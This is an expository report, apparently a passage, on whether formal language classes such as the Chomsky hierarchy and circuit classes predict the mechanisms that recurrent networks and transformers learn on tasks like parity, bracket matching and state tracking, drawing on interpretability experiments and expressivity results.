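# Using formal language classes to predict the mechanisms neural networks learn

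## What is a formal language class, and how could it predict a mechanism?

Formal language theory classifies sets of strings by the kind of machine that can recognize them. Mechanistic interpretability researchers take trained neural networks apart to find out what computation goes on inside. If we know what kind of machine a task requires, can we predict what a network trained on that task will contain? Much of the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial languages, because researchers know exactly which rule produced the data.

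### Strings, languages and machines

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a formal language is a set of strings, usually an infinite one. A recognizer is a machine that reads a string and accepts it if it belongs to the language. The machine's description is finite, so it can't list every string in an infinite language. The machine has to keep track of something about the string instead, and how much it has to track depends on the language.

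In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky turned this into a ranking of four nested classes of language, now called the Chomsky hierarchy. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) pairs each class with the machine and memory it needs.

The regular languages sit at the bottom. Their machine is the finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state $q_t$ from the current state and the next symbol $\sigma_t$:

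$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

The automaton accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, requires two states. The automaton switches state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0, which works for strings of any length.

The context-free languages are one level up. They are recognized by the pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, a pile of unlimited height where the machine can read and remove only the top item. The standard example is the Dyck language, the strings of correctly nested brackets, which includes "[()]" but not "([)]". The machine pushes each opening bracket onto the stack, and at each closing bracket it checks that the top item matches and removes it. If there is only one type of bracket, the machine needs only a counter that goes up at "("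 and down at ")", and it accepts the string if the counter never drops below zero and ends at zero. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, explains why counters are not enough for two types. The machine must then keep track of the order of the open brackets, and the number of possible orders grows exponentially with length, while the number of configurations of a set of counters grows only polynomially.

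Context-sensitive languages need a linear-bounded automaton, which can read and write anywhere on a tape about as long as the input. The usual example is the set of strings whose second half repeats the first, such as 011011. A stack doesn't help with these strings because it returns the first half in reverse order. That reversal makes a stack ideal for palindromes, which are context-free. Above all these classes are the recursively enumerable languages, which need a Turing machine, whose tape is unlimited.

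These distinctions hold only for strings of unlimited length. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) points out that any maximum length makes every language finite and many of the classes identical. A finite automaton can recognize any finite set of strings by giving each string its own path of states, so "strings of at most 50 symbols written twice" is regular, just like parity. Experimenters therefore care a great deal about length generalization, meaning accuracy on inputs longer than any in training. Accuracy at the training lengths alone does not establish that a network does what the class's machine does.

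### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent neural network reads its input one token at a time (a token is a symbol here, and usually a piece of a word in a language model). It carries a state vector $h$ and updates it at each token $u_t$ with the same learned function:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

This is the finite automaton's equation with vectors in place of discrete states. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) observe in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a recurrent network can simulate any finite automaton if $g$ can represent the transition rule.

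Transformers, the architecture behind almost all current language models, process the tokens in parallel. An embedding turns each token into a vector and adds information about its position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector at each position, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The answer comes from the residual stream after the last layer, usually at the last position.

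An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head computes from every position's vector a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and its output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In most language models position $i$ can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Two extreme cases are worth keeping in mind. If all the scores $q_i \cdot k_j$ are equal, the head takes a plain average, and on a string of bits that average can be the fraction of 1s. If one score is far above the rest, the head copies the value from a single position.

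A transformer has no state that it updates at every token. Information passes through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a few dozen, however long the string is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives this as the main reason theorists now compare transformers with fixed-depth Boolean circuits more than with Chomsky's machines. Others compare them with small programming languages such as C-RASP, whose basic operation is counting. Recurrent networks fit Chomsky's original hierarchy much more naturally.

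### Looking inside a trained network

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decompose it into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test the hypothesis. It criticizes the field for often presenting hypotheses as conclusions. Much of this reverse engineering relies on two tools, which support quite different claims.

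A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a network's internal activations. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026), for example, trained linear probes to predict how deep a stack would be at each token. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses. The stack study therefore also removed the probe's direction from the activations while the network was running.

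Activation patching starts from an intervention of this kind. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the network on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while replacing one activation with its saved value. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

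The direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into a run that doesn't tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary*. If the answer depends on two components both being right, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who only restored components one at a time would therefore miss both.

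In interpretability research, a circuit is the set of components that produce a behaviour. These circuits are unrelated to the Boolean circuits of complexity theory. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually test whether the set is sufficient and don't claim that it is the smallest such set. It is also often unclear whether the set is complete. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists completeness among the assumptions behind patching studies and gives examples of well-known studies that never stated this assumption.

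If language classes reliably predicted mechanisms, they would help with both problems. Researchers would have a hypothesis before examining a network. Sharkey and colleagues recall that when a small transformer learned to do modular addition using a Fourier transform, researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect. Researchers could also check whether an explanation is missing something. For example, an explanation of how a network handles brackets nested to any depth must include something that can do what a stack does.

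### From class to mechanism

The prediction depends on a chain of four claims:

1. The task belongs to a certain language class.
2. The architecture can express that class, meaning that some setting of its weights solves the task at every length.
3. Training finds such a general solution.
4. The solution has the form that the class suggests, such as a stack for nested brackets.

Choosing the class also takes judgment. If brackets come in two types and can't nest deeper than three, a stack of the open brackets has only fifteen possible contents (one empty, two of height one, four of height two, eight of height three). A finite automaton with a state for each can recognize the language, so the language is regular. Nesting in natural language rarely goes deep, so this is the realistic case, and it isn't obvious whether to expect a network to learn a stack or a lookup among fifteen states. The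 class can also depend on the form of the task. Delétang and colleagues mention string reversal, where the possible inputs form a regular language and so do the possible outputs, but the function from one to the other needs a stack.

Whether an architecture can express a task depends on details of the mathematical model. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proved that transformers with hard attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring position, can represent neither parity nor nested brackets of two types. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer with soft attention that recognizes parity at any length. Their design needed a positional encoding that depends on the length of the whole input, which is not standard practice. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026),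 in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, have since proved that a one-layer transformer cannot recognize parity, and have given a four-layer construction without the impractical assumptions of earlier ones. Anyone who bases a prediction on whether transformers can recognize parity therefore has to specify which kind of transformer they mean.

Even when weights that recognize a language exist, gradient descent may not find them. The network that Chiang and Cholak built by hand had perfect accuracy on parity for strings of up to 1,000 bits, but the transformers they trained in the usual way failed to learn it. Strobl and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same outcome on strings of only 2 to 50 bits. A less visible failure is when a network fits all its training data with a method that breaks down on longer strings. A researcher who examined that network would find a real mechanism,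 but not one that recognizes the infinite language the theory describes.

The inference seems weakest for the form of the solution. For nested brackets, the textbook machine suggests a transformer that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, the item that would be on top of the stack. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers to at least 97% accuracy on such a language and typically did not find this pattern. They also proved that uniform attention can support a perfect solution. The networks could still do something stack-like across all their parts together, and the paper criticizes inferring a mechanism from a single part. Networks trained on the same task can also differ from each other. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), some models that had learned to track a sequence of reorderings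 showed signs of one algorithm, and others showed signs of another.

### Three ways to find the parity of 10110

The form of the solution is a separate claim, as a small example shows. The string 10110 has three 1s, so its parity is odd. One way to find this is to keep a running bit that starts at 0 and flips at each 1. Its values after each of the five symbols are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the final 1 means odd. This method is the two-state automaton itself, and it takes one step per symbol.

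Another way is to count the 1s and divide by two. Here the count is 3, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the parity is odd. The transformer that Chiang and Cholak constructed does a version of this. It puts a marker in front of the string, which makes six positions, and numbers them from zero. A first-layer head with uniform attention computes the average number of 1s per position, here 3/6. The first MLP uses that average to flag position 3, the position whose number equals the count. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows that the flagged position is odd. The construction uses two layers for strings of any length.

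One can also combine the symbols in pairs, in repeated rounds. The pairs (1,0) and (1,1) have parities 1 and 0, and the last 0 goes through unpaired, which leaves 1, 0, 0. A second round leaves 1, 0, and a third leaves 1. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, so a million bits take twenty rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every finite automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows logarithmically with the length of the input.

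The three methods agree on every string, so they recognize the same language, and no test of inputs against outputs could distinguish perfect versions of them. The class of the language can't distinguish them either. "Regular" means that a machine reading one symbol at a time can recognize the language with a fixed amount of memory, but a network may use more, as the counting method does because its count grows with the string. Knowing the architecture narrows the options somewhat. A transformer that spent one layer on each update of a running bit would run out of layers on any string with more symbols than it has layers, so counting or a tree is a better guess for long strings. For a recurrent network, the running bit is the obvious guess.

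The methods leave different intermediate values for a researcher to look for. The strings 10110 and 10000 both have an odd number of 1s, but the first has three and the second has one. A network that keeps only a running bit would be in the same state after either string, while a counting network would be in different states. A tree would at some stage hold the parity of the third and fourth symbols alone, which a running bit never computes. If a probe reads 3 from the first string and 1 from the second, that is only weak evidence of counting, because a network can carry a count without using it to produce its answer. It would be more convincing if overwriting the 3 with the count from a string with four 1s changed the answer to even.

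## Does the Chomsky hierarchy predict what networks generalize on?

The Chomsky hierarchy mostly predicts what simple recurrent networks generalize on, but it mostly fails for transformers. In the founding experiment, Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on fifteen tasks from three levels of the hierarchy, using strings of at most 40 symbols for training and up to 500 for testing.

### The fifteen tasks

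Four of the tasks are regular. One is parity, and another, "even pairs", amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string are equal. "Cycle navigation" involves finding where you end up after a series of steps around a ring of five places, and simple modular arithmetic involves evaluating an expression such as 1+2−4 modulo 5.

Four more tasks are context-free: reversing a string, carrying out pushes and pops on a given stack, evaluating arithmetic with brackets, and solving an equation with brackets. The remaining seven are context-sensitive: writing a string twice, finding the symbol hidden in a string written twice, listing the odd positions before the even ones, sorting a string over five symbols, adding binary numbers, multiplying binary numbers, and computing square roots.

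Delétang and colleagues compared five main architectures: a transformer, a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a Stack-RNN and a Tape-RNN. The LSTM is a recurrent network with a separate memory cell that can work as a counter. The Stack-RNN and Tape-RNN each add an external memory to the simple RNN. At each step, the Stack-RNN blends three actions (push, pop, do nothing) in proportions it computes from its current state. Gradient descent can adjust these proportions smoothly. The Tape-RNN blends writing and moving on a tape in the same way, and can also jump by the length of the input.

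Each network read the whole input and then filled in a row of blanks with its answer. The score was the share of correct output symbols, averaged over lengths 41 to 500. Delétang and colleagues counted a score of at least 90% as success and used the best run across ten random initializations and several training settings. Guessing scores 50% on most tasks and 20% on some. The table gives the number of tasks on which each architecture succeeded.

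| Network | Regular (4 tasks) | Context-free (4) | Context-sensitive (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack-RNN | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tape-RNN | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 (sorting) |
| Transformer | 1 (even pairs) | 0 | 1 (sorting) |

The first three rows are close to what the hierarchy predicts. The RNN reached the context-free level with a stack and the context-sensitive level with a tape. Some of the exceptions have plausible explanations. The number of steps needed for multiplication grows with the square of the input length, but these networks get only a few steps per symbol. The LSTM may succeed at sorting because sorting a string over five symbols only requires counting how often each symbol appears.

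Delétang and colleagues built the stack and the tape into the networks, so the experiment tests only whether gradient descent learns to use a suitable memory, not whether it would create one. The table also shows the best runs. On the hidden-symbol task, the Tape-RNN's best run scored 100%, but its average was 66%. The average matters more to someone about to examine how one particular network works.

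Small model size or short training doesn't explain the scores in the transformer row, at least within the range that Delétang and colleagues tested. They tried up to 25 layers and ten million training steps, and the scores generally didn't improve.

### What the recurrent networks had learned

Delétang and colleagues also examined the internal states of some of the networks. In the RNN trained on parity, these states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the last symbol. The clusters correspond to the states of a finite automaton, although the textbook automaton for parity has only two.

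On three tasks, the class of the task predicted the mechanism the Stack-RNN learned. On bracketed arithmetic, it pushed its current result at every opening bracket and popped it at the matching closing bracket. On string reversal, it pushed until the input ended and then popped until the stack was empty. On parity, where a stack doesn't help, it never pushed. The architecture represents the push and pop proportions explicitly, so this evidence is more direct than evidence from a probe.

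On sorting, by contrast, the Stack-RNN scored 78%, above chance but short of success. It used its stack as a set of counters, so a network that has a stack doesn't necessarily use it as a stack.

Training length also mattered. When the training strings for reversal were shorter than ten symbols, the Stack-RNN failed on longer ones. Delétang and colleagues suspect that it had learned something like a lookup table. The task and architecture were unchanged, so a researcher could not have predicted the mechanism from them alone.

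### Training networks to recognize languages

Chomsky's levels classify sets of strings, but eight of Delétang and colleagues' fifteen tasks ask for a whole string as the answer, and the other seven ask for one symbol. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) object that such experiments test a hierarchy of string-to-string functions, which theorists understand less well. Delétang and colleagues had acknowledged that they were ranking functions. They argued that each level uses the same kind of machine for functions as for languages, except that it also produces output, and that nobody has a general method for generating the non-member strings that a recognizer has to train on.

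The hidden-symbol task shows why the objection matters. The task is labeled context-sensitive because checking that a string consists of two identical halves is context-sensitive. But the network never has to check this, since every input is a doubled string with one symbol hidden. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) points out that the parity of the visible 1s determines the hidden symbol. A doubled binary string has an even number of 1s, so if an odd number are visible, as in 01100_10, the hidden symbol must be a 1. A two-state automaton can therefore solve the task by tracking whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s.

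It would also explain why, in the original experiments, an RNN with a more elaborate stack solved this task perfectly but failed every other context-sensitive one, and why it still solved the task after Delétang and colleagues reduced its stack to a single cell.

Butoi and colleagues turned the tasks into languages. In their version of the hidden-symbol task, a string belongs to the language only if it is doubled and the hidden symbol is a 1. Parity alone no longer works, because a network that computed only parity would accept many strings that aren't doubled.

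For each language, the method needs a way to sample members of a given length and a test for membership. Half of the examples are members. To make a non-member, the method either draws a random string or takes a member and randomly inserts, deletes or replaces a few symbols. It discards the result if it belongs to the language. The edited strings are important because random strings often look nothing like members, so a network could reject them without having learned the rule.

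The benchmark has 18 languages, of which seven are regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), which introduces a test for pretrained language models, notes that neither this benchmark nor the fifteen tasks cover the top level of the hierarchy, the recursively enumerable languages. Butoi and colleagues trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols for each language, and tested them on strings of up to 500.

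They ran every experiment twice, using validation strings to decide when to stop training and which network to keep. In one set of runs, these strings were no longer than the training strings. In the other, they had up to 80 symbols, which gives an architecture a better chance of showing that it can reach a general solution. The table shows the best accuracy with the longer validation strings for seven of the languages. Dyck-(2,3) is the regular bracket language from the first section, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of three.

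| Language | Level | Simple RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | Regular | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Regular | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Modular arithmetic | Regular | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Dyck-(2,3) | Regular | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Majority (more 1s than 0s) | Context-free | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A string, a marker, its reverse | Context-free | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
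| A string, a marker, its copy | Context-sensitive | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Majority is the only non-regular language on which any network reached 1.00, and the transformer's 1.00 is rounded up. The 0.95 for copying is less impressive given that a network can get about 75% by accepting every member and rejecting only the random strings. Checking for a single marker in the middle would also catch some of the edited strings. Butoi and colleagues examined the transformer's errors on Dyck-(2,3) and one other regular language, and found that it struggled most with strings one or two edits away from a member.

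For the two recurrent networks, the boundary between regular and non-regular languages holds fairly well under both methods. One exception is cycle navigation, where no architecture scored above 0.93, although the RNN and the LSTM had both scored 100% on the original task. They failed on strings with the right format but the wrong final position. Butoi and colleagues didn't test networks with a stack or a tape, so the evidence for the upper levels still comes only from the string-to-string experiments.

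### Where transformers break the order

Parity and majority both depend only on how many 1s a string contains. Parity is regular and majority isn't, so the Chomsky hierarchy predicts that parity is easier. But transformers do much worse on parity, scoring 0.60 compared with 1.00 on majority.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, had already found this pattern across 27 languages. They trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols to predict which symbols could come next. Transformers did well on several languages that need counters, including the context-sensitive language of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols from that language, a transformer without positional encodings, in which each position could attend only to itself and earlier ones, scored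 100%. The same architecture did poorly on regular languages that involve counting modulo a number, such as parity, while LSTMs did well on them.

Uniform attention explains the successes. Suppose each "(" contributes +1 and each ")" contributes −1. A head that averages over the first $i$ positions then outputs

$$\frac{\#\text{“(”} - \#\text{“)”}}{i}$$

which is the nesting depth divided by the length so far. The sign of this number reveals whether there have been too many closing brackets, and zero means that the brackets balance. When Bhattamishra and colleagues examined trained transformers, their internal values correlated strongly with this construction.

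The same averaging isn't good enough for cycle navigation. The transformers of Delétang and colleagues scored 62% on this task, well above the 20% expected from guessing. Their attention heads averaged over the whole sequence, which gives the frequency of each kind of move. To find the final position, the network has to recover exact counts from these frequencies. This gets harder in longer strings, because one extra step changes a frequency by 1/20 in a string of 20 moves but only by 1/500 in a string of 500. The activations for the five possible answers formed separate clusters at length 20 but increasingly overlapped as the strings got longer. The report later discusses why training so rarely finds a better method for parity.

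The Chomsky hierarchy ranks machines by how they can store and retrieve information, which is the wrong way to rank transformers. A recurrent network stores everything it has read in a state of fixed size, so adding a stack or tape changes what it can do. A transformer keeps a vector for every position and can read all of them at every layer, but its fixed number of layers limits how many consecutive steps it can take. Whether a task can be done in parallel therefore matters, and the hierarchy doesn't measure that. Parity takes almost no memory, but the obvious method needs one step per symbol. Sorting requires several counters, but attention can collect all the counts at once because they don't depend on the order of the symbols.

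An experiment with stacks fits this explanation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *STACKTRANS*, put stacks between the layers of a transformer and updated them token by token. Accuracy on string reversal rose from 55% to 100%, as expected. But accuracy also rose from 50% to 100% on parity and from 20% to 100% on cycle navigation, neither of which needs a stack. These gains probably came from having any state that carries over from one token to the next. Most context-sensitive tasks stayed near chance, as they had for the Stack-RNN. Stacks also seem to help with language-like structure. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, found that transformers with a type of stack that can follow several possible histories generalized best on tests of hierarchical syntax.

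Positional encoding is a separate problem. Delétang and colleagues suspected that transformers failed partly because long strings contain positions that were absent from training. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) addressed this by drawing the training positions at random from a much larger range, which raised average accuracy on the fifteen tasks by 12 percentage points. According to figures collected by He and Wu, the best transformer in that work reached 95% on string reversal, which is context-free, and 100% on the hidden-symbol task. It stayed at 53% on parity and 28% on simple modular arithmetic, which are both regular. Randomizing the positions therefore made the mismatch with Chomsky's order worse.

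These figures also cast doubt on He and Wu's view that the transformer solved the hidden-symbol task by computing parity, as an LSTM can. The transformers these figures describe couldn't compute parity on long strings. The network seems more likely to have looked up the matching position in the other half of the string.

The outcome can depend on how the transformer produces its answer. Delétang and colleagues also trained transformers that wrote their output one symbol at a time and could read back what they had written. These scored 100% on duplicating a string, a context-sensitive task that the original version had failed, but dropped to 40% on sorting.

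### The same tasks with a spatial memory

He and Wu returned to the fifteen tasks with a memory modelled on the brain's navigation system. It has three "clocks", each of which cycles through 2,310 readings. At every step, a learned recurrent controller can move each clock forwards or backwards by up to two readings or reset it to zero, and it writes a record of that step. It can then retrieve what it wrote the last time a clock showed a matching reading. The controller receives only the retrieved record and whether there was a match, not the readings themselves. He and Wu designed the memory by hand, and training adjusts only the controller.

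They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested at every length from 41 to 500. Their threshold, an average of 99% over three runs, was stricter than the original one. Each run could restart up to five times if it failed to fit the training lengths. The network solved nine tasks: three of the four regular ones, two of the four context-free ones and four of the seven context-sensitive ones.

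He and Wu say that no LSTM or transformer solves five of these: reversal, stack manipulation, duplication, odd positions first, and binary addition. But the 95% transformer would count as solving reversal under the original threshold, the transformer that read back its own output had already solved duplication, and the Tape-RNN had solved all five.

In every network trained on reversal, one clock moved forward by one reading per input symbol and back by one per answer, as a stack pointer does. In every network trained on duplication, a clock went back to zero and ran forward again. When He and Wu disabled the retrieval of records, accuracy on all five tasks fell to about chance, so these networks depended on the memory.

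The theory also predicts how reversal should fail once a string is longer than the clock's cycle. If the cycle has $L$ readings and the string has $n > L$ symbols, the first $L$ answers should be correct and the rest should be right half the time:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{L + \tfrac{1}{2}(n-L)}{n}$$

With a cycle of 60, accuracy on a string of 120 symbols should be 75%. He and Wu swapped in clocks of various sizes after training, and the measured accuracies differed from the formula by an average of 0.27 percentage points. With clocks of about a million readings, networks trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error. This is much stronger evidence for a mechanism than accuracy on strings of 500 would be, though the hand-built memory had already ruled out many alternatives.

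The network's failures don't follow Chomsky's levels. It solved binary addition, which is context-sensitive, but failed on bracketed arithmetic, which is context-free. According to He and Wu's analysis, sorting five kinds of symbol takes four clocks, and training with four clocks produced a network that sorted correctly at every tested length. One clock should be enough for bracketed arithmetic, but no run fitted even the training lengths. Two of the three runs answered nearly as well without the memory as with it. They had learned a mechanism that partly solved short problems, but it wasn't the one the theory describes.

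### Which architectures fit the hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy fits the simple RNN, the Stack-RNN and the Tape-RNN best, though it works more as an upper limit on what they can generalize on than as a prediction of what they will. In the original experiments, none of these networks succeeded on a task above the level that matches its memory, but several failed on tasks at or below that level. LSTMs need an extra category for counting tasks, which span several levels. He and Wu's network needs a category based on how many clocks a task requires and how those clocks have to move.

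Transformers need a different classification. The four original regular tasks suggest dividing languages by whether they require counting modulo a number, since transformers passed the one task that doesn't and failed the three that do. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* describes parity as in some sense the simplest language that requires modular counting, so an architecture that can't compute parity can recognize almost none of the others. But this division isn't sufficient either, because the transformers of Butoi and colleagues scored at most 0.82 on Dyck-(2,3), which requires no modular counting.

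## What can transformers and recurrent networks compute in principle?

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can in principle keep track of a number through any series of additions modulo 5, if its arithmetic is precise enough. It probably can't keep track of five objects through any series of swaps, whereas some recurrent networks can. These are expressivity results, which establish whether suitable weights exist but not whether training finds them.

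### Circuits and depth

A Boolean circuit takes a fixed number of input bits and passes them through gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps have to happen one after another. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a language needs a family of circuits, one per length. Complexity theorists ask how the depth grows with the length $n$ when the size may grow only polynomially. They use these classes:

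- AC0 has constant depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs.
- TC0 also has constant depth, and adds majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 has depth proportional to $\log n$, with AND and OR gates that take only two inputs.

Each class contains the one before it. Theorists proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC0, but it is in TC0 because majority gates can count, so those two classes differ. Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ.

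A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it resembles a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with input length. Attention averages over up to $n$ positions, which constant-depth circuits can do with majority gates but not with only AND and OR gates. This makes TC0 the natural class for comparison.

The comparison requires an assumption about how precisely the network stores its numbers. Strobl and colleagues explain why many theorists let the number of bits grow with $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input. With a constant number of bits, a head that attends equally to all $n$ positions gives each a weight of $1/n$, which rounds to zero when the input is long enough. With $\log n$ bits, or about 20 for a million tokens, the network can represent both positions and averages. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that fixed-depth transformers with this "log precision"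 can compute only functions in TC0.

### A ladder of state tracking

Circuit classes are coarse, since TC0 contains tasks as different as parity and sorting. For finite automata, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proposes a finer ranking based on what a program does to its variables.

| Program | Effect of an update | Type of monoid |
|---|---|---|
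| let x = 4 | Sets a constant once | R-trivial |
| x = 4, later x = 2 | Overwrites the old value | Aperiodic |
| x = x + 5 | Changes the value by an amount, wrapping around at a maximum | Soluble |
| (x, y) = (y, x) | Swaps two variables | General finite |

A monoid is a set of updates that includes "do nothing" and contains the combined effect of any two of its members. When three updates are combined in order, the result must be the same whether the first two or the last two are combined first. Every finite automaton has a monoid, because each input symbol updates the state in a fixed way. The monoid for parity has two members, "keep" and "flip", and two flips combine to give "keep". The word problem for a monoid is to compute the overall effect of a sequence of updates.

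Each class in the table includes the classes above it and has an exact definition. For an element $x$ of a monoid $M$, let $xM$ be the set of results that further updates can produce after $x$. The monoid is R-trivial if $xM = yM$ only when $x = y$. In other words, once an update has changed the overall effect, no later update can restore the earlier effect. A constant behaves this way because no update can unset it.

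In an aperiodic monoid, repeating any single update eventually stops having any effect, so for every $x$ there is an $n$ with $x^n = x^{n+1}$. Setting a variable to 2 twice is the same as setting it once, whereas repeatedly adding 1 modulo 5 keeps changing the value. A sequence of different updates can still return to earlier values, as when a program sets a variable to 4, then 2, then 4 again. The aperiodic monoids correspond exactly to the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that don't need modular counting. Dyck-(2,3), on which transformers did poorly in the experiments of Butoi and colleagues, is star-free. Parity and cycle navigation do need modular counting, so they require soluble monoids that aren't aperiodic.

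A group is a monoid in which every update has an inverse. A finite group is soluble if you can build it from counters modulo prime numbers, and a monoid is soluble if every group inside it is soluble. The reorderings of two, three or four objects all form soluble groups, but S5, the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects, is not soluble. The label "swapping variables" is therefore too broad, because a program that only swaps four variables stays on the soluble rung.

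### Breaking an automaton into units

The ladder comes from a theorem Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965, which proves that a cascade of basic units can simulate any finite automaton. Each unit receives only the input and the states of the units before it. Decomposing an automaton this way is a little like factoring a number into primes, except that an automaton can have several decompositions.

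The basic units are flip-flops, which are memory cells that store the last value written to them, and simple groups, which can't be broken down further. The soluble simple groups are the counters modulo a prime. The R-trivial class needs only a weaker flip-flop that can be set once and never reset. The aperiodic class needs ordinary flip-flops, and the soluble class needs both flip-flops and counters. Anything outside these classes needs at least one simple group in which the order of updates matters.

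The reorderings of three objects show how a cascade works. Three people at a round table can be reordered by rotating them, reversing their order around the table, or doing both. To keep track of the seating, we need a bit for whether the order is reversed and a three-position dial for the rotation. Each reversal flips the bit, whatever the dial shows, and the bit determines which way the dial turns. This cascade is a counter modulo 2 followed by a counter modulo 3.

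S5 has no such decomposition into counters, because the 60 reorderings that take an even number of swaps form a simple group in which the order of applying them matters.

A cascade is useful for transformers because its length doesn't depend on the length of the input. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* builds each unit from a fixed block of layers and stacks the blocks, so later blocks can read the states that earlier ones computed at every position. The construction uses log precision and "averaging hard attention", where a head attends equally to all positions that share the highest score.

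A flip-flop takes one layer. The scores rise slightly with position, so the head finds the most recent write and copies its value. A counter modulo a prime $p$ takes eight layers. For each possible step size $r$, a head with uniform attention counts the number $c_r$ of steps of that size so far, and the network then computes

$$\left(\sum_{r=1}^{p-1} r\,(c_r \bmod p)\right) \bmod p$$

Reducing each count first keeps the sum small. The two counters for three objects take 16 layers in total, whether there are ten reorderings or ten million. These layers compute the dial's position from counts of forward and backward turns, without stepping through the states in order as the textbook automaton would, updating once per symbol.

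### Placing the architectures

Several recent recurrent networks are linear, which means that they update their state by multiplying it by a matrix and adding something:

$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

Here both $A$ and $B$ can depend on the current token $x_t$. Linear updates make training fast because a computer can combine them in pairs instead of working through them in order. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a non-linear recurrent network, such as an LSTM, can't combine updates this way because it applies a non-linear function to its state at every step.

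State-space models such as Mamba usually have a diagonal matrix $A$, which rescales each number in the state separately. A single layer of this kind can't move one stored number into another's place. Gated DeltaNet uses a richer update:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The key $k_t$ selects a direction in the state matrix $S$, $v_t$ is the new value to store there, and the gate $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old state remains. If $\beta_t = 0$, the update leaves the stored values alone. If $\beta_t = 1$, it erases the old value at that key and writes the new one, which is a flip-flop. If $\beta_t = 2$, it reflects the state. With $k_t = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and nothing to write, the matrix becomes

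$$I - 2k_tk_t^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps two stored items. The eigenvalues of the matrix, the factors by which it stretches the state along particular directions, are 1 and $1 - \beta_t$. Allowing $\beta_t$ to go up to 2 instead of 1 therefore means allowing negative eigenvalues, down to −1.

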